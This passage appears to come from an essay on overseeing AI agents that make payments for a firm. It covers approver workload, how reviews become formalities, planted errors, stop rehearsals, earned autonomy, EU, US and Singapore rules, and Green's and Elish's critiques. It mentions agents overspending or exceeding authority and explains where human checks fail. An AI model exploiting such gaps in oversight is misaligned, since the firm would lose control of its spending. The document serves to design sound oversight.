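| Daily and weekly totals | | 4 |
| Purchases by hand, for practice | 12, at twenty minutes each | 4 |
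| Rehearsals and near misses | | 1 |
| Total | | About 59 |

At $30 an hour, the tasks that the firm hadn't already paid for add $560 a month. This brings the total cost of oversight, including the approver, record checks, samples and planted errors, to $3,110, slightly more than the $3,000 of ordinary wrong payments. Savings on box counts and suppliers' statements reduce the total to $2,610. Either amount is worth spending only because the same arrangements also guard against the rare $20,000 or $50,000 loss.

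Suppose meetings, holidays and other interruptions leave a full-time owner with 120 useful hours a month. The number of similar agents that person can own is then

120 ÷ (30 hours of approvals + 29 hours of other work) = 2.0

When the firm gives the owner a third agent to oversee, the owner spends less time on each request but still answers all of them, so the change isn't visible. The table assumes that the owner does all the other work properly and divides the remaining time among the approvals.

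| Agents | Requests each working day | Time for each request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 34 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 51 | Under 2 minutes |
| 4 | 69 | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 86 | None |

Two minutes is too short to phone a supplier and get an answer, so with three agents the owner has to approve some payments because they look right, and with four the review is a formality. A director who checks only whether the owner answered every request would see no difference between two agents and four, so the firm should record how long each approval took and how many planted errors the owner caught.

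If a checker cut held payments to 96 per agent, the owner could cover three agents instead of two. The gain is small because the other 29 hours stay the same. Even two agents may be too many for one person. Their held payments, samples and planted errors take 80 hours a month. Bainbridge puts the limit for concentration at half an hour, so that work would fill between seven and eight sessions every working day.

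These averages also assume that faults happen one at a time. If three agents run on the same model, one bad update can break them all at once. An owner who needs three hours to understand each fault reaches the third agent after six hours, and by then that agent has overspent by $12,000. The owner should therefore stop all three before trying to understand any of the faults.

### Keeping the owner competent

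An owner who only reads lists will slowly lose the skill to judge them. To slow this loss, the payment software picks twelve of the agent's tasks at random each month for the owner to do by hand. The owner finds the supplier, places the order, and asks the person who wanted the goods whether they were right. This also gives the firm twelve prices to compare with what the agent usually pays.

The evidence for this comes from an aviation experiment published in 1996. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people fly a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engine. Over a long period, people missed most of the automation's failures. The researchers then had some of them do the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation came back, those people caught significantly more of its failures. The manual session lasted only minutes and took place in a laboratory,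 so it is a guess that an afternoon of purchasing by hand would help for a month.

Practice also has to exercise the skills most likely to fade. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. Their control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where they were and noticing that an instrument had failed. Similarly, without practice, a purchasing agent's owner is more likely to forget that $46 is too much for a case of tape than to forget how to order one from a website.

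The owner and the deputy could also swap jobs every few months. Naval navigators catch each other's mistakes partly because they have held each other's positions, and a deputy who has never run the agent will hesitate to stop it. Swapping also makes theft harder to hide, and an owner who knows which payments nobody reviews is well placed to steal. There is little direct evidence that rotation helps people catch an AI system's errors. The firm also loses some of what the owner had learned about odd suppliers and recurring faults, though the loss is small if the same two people keep swapping.

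Once a quarter, the finance director could rehearse a stop by telling the owner, without warning, that the agent is overspending, and timing how long it takes until the last order goes out. The first rehearsal will probably reveal a problem, such as a password that only one person has or a cloud account that keeps running after the card is frozen. If practice cuts the time to stop from three hours to ten minutes, it saves about $5,700 the next time an agent overspends by $2,000 an hour. A rehearsal costs about $50 in delayed payments, plus a few hours of staff time. The argument for rehearsing is based on this arithmetic and on failures like Knight Capital's, not on any trial with spending agents.

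Near misses deserve a review because people tend to count them as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) had people judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Participants rated a manager whose mission had escaped disaster by luck closer to one who had succeeded than to one who had failed. Suppose a forged invoice at the example firm fails only because the thief mistyped an account number. It won't appear in any report of losses because no money was lost. The owner should still record it and ask which check should have caught it.

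### Letting an agent earn its freedom

Bengio and colleagues' principle on human oversight allows a firm to relax approvals as an agent proves reliable, so that the agent's autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This seems to conflict with the finding that people monitor systems less closely when those systems have been reliable. A firm that relaxes its checks because of an agent's good record loses some protection, and it loses more if the people still checking are also less attentive.

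Still, a good argument for the principle is that taking safe payments out of the approver's queue makes errors more common among the rest, and so easier to catch. Anthropic's research on how people use its agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This suggests that they watch the agent differently, but doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

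Whether an agent can earn its freedom depends on how much one mistake costs. A five-minute review costs $2.50. For a $48 order, it pays for itself only if more than about 5% of such orders are wrong. With the factor of 3 that auditors use for a sample without errors, the firm needs

3 ÷ 0.052 = 58 clean reviews

to be 95% confident that the rate is below that. The agent can earn its freedom on small orders within days. Now take a changed bank account, where a mistake might cost $20,000. Review is worth $2.50 unless fewer than one change in 8,000 is fraudulent, and it would take 24,000 clean reviews to show that. If the agent came across 120 new or changed accounts a month, it would need almost 17 years. No realistic record could justify removing that check.

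The other weakness is that the agent's record of reliability comes from its reviewers. If 5.2% of the $48 orders are wrong, a perfect reviewer has about a 5% chance of approving 58 in a row. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors, like Anthropic's testers, has a 66% chance of doing so. A careless reviewer therefore makes the agent look reliable, and the firm responds by checking it less. Clean reviews should count towards giving the agent more freedom only if the same reviewer has been catching planted errors.

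The example firm could relax approvals for one type of payment at a time and still hold one in 20 of those payments at random, so that it would notice if the error rate rose. It should return to the old rules for a new model version. It should also do so when an agent begins to deal with unfamiliar suppliers, because the agent's record with honest sellers is little guide to how it handles dishonest ones.

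### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring an owner like this. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires an organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that in practice companies point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

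Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July to delay them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains both articles. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards were late.

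Even then, most ordinary spending agents will fall outside Article 14. *Annex III* lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, but not buying supplies. Article 14 is also meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not to stop a firm wasting its own money on batteries. Some systems that spend money are on the list, however. An agent that places targeted job adverts falls under recruitment, and a system that a public authority uses to grant or reclaim essential benefits is also high-risk, which would include a European version of Michigan's MiDAS.

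General-purpose agents are a less certain case. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An agent that pays a firm's invoices could therefore be high-risk because of how its maker advertises it. A company that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use may also take on the maker's duties. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

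The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, requires every organisation that uses AI at work to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, which smaller firms found burdensome.

Listed companies in the United States have duties that apply whether a person or an AI agent makes the payment. Since 1977, the Securities Exchange Act has required them to keep internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation, and to compare their records with their actual assets at reasonable intervals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. An agent's written mandate could serve as a general authorisation if the company can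 show which payments fell within it. But these laws are mainly about accurate accounts, and accounts can be accurate even when money is wasted, such as when an agent buys the wrong batteries and the ledger correctly shows $480 for batteries.

Most listed companies assess their controls against a framework from COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance bodies. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework's 17 principles to AI and sets out minimum controls for eight kinds of use. These include automated transaction processing, reconciliation and autonomous task execution, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance isn't law, and KPMG (2026) distinguishes it from the framework itself, which carries more authority. Even so, an auditor may well ask why a company has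 ignored it.

Brokers have more specific advice from FINRA, the industry body that oversees them in the United States. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned about agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or work in too many steps for anyone to audit. The report describes monitoring such as keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). For agents, FINRA suggests that firms consider access restrictions, tracking of actions and guardrails, as the consultancy iason summarises it. These are suggestions for meeting existing rules. FINRA's 2027 report covers agents again, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026). In Britain, the Financial Conduct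 Authority reminded firms in November that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when it uses agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

Singapore has written a voluntary framework specifically for agents. Bengio and colleagues report that it calls for human approval at four points: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. The example firm's four rules for holding payments are similar. In a case study, the authority that wrote the framework also recommends a kill switch that runs separately from the agent.

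### Green's objection

Ben Green thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what most of them ask, because they defer to the algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. He also argued that an agency can use the human overseer to justify adopting a flawed system, and that both the agency and the vendor can then avoid answering for it. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly objects to people treating human oversight as a panacea.

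Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks that overseers "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. A firm could satisfy this wording with a training slide, but in experiments where people searched for rare targets, telling them about the problem did little to reduce their misses.

Green wants agencies to present evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it, and to open that evidence to public review. The owner's role meets part of this demand. The firm can plant errors to measure what share of wrong payments the owner catches, and rely on the owner only to that extent. If the owner catches 14%, the firm has to set its caps as if 86% of errors will get through. If it can't afford those losses, it shouldn't let the agent make payments.

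The role doesn't settle whether the firm should have bought the agent, and an owner whose job depends on the agent is unlikely to recommend scrapping it. The role also doesn't provide any public review, but this matters less for a private firm that mostly risks its own money. Green's objection is much stronger for governments, which he was writing about. The people whom Michigan's agency wrongly accused had no say in how it used its software, and staff involvement didn't save many of them.

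### Elish's objection

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They received much of the blame, although the design of the automation had helped put them in that position.

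A named owner with a stop button could easily become such a crumple zone. If a forged invoice costs the example firm $20,000, everybody will know who was responsible for the agent.

The firm can reduce this danger by making people responsible only for what they control. The owner is responsible for following the list and for stopping the agent when a written trigger is met. A false stop made in good faith should never count against the owner. The finance director is responsible for the caps, the number of agents per owner and the decision to use the agent. When the director assigns a third agent, the owner should be able to object in writing, and the director should have to sign the reply. If an error later gets through a two-minute review, the record shows who decided that two minutes was enough.

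Some of Elish's objection remains. The owner doesn't control the model, can't see why it chose one supplier over another, and may learn of an update only afterwards. The firm's internal rules don't bind newspapers or courts, and a director who wants somebody to blame can ignore the record. The firm's contract can at least require the agent's maker to announce updates in advance and help investigate failures, since the owner can stop a faulty model but can't repair it.
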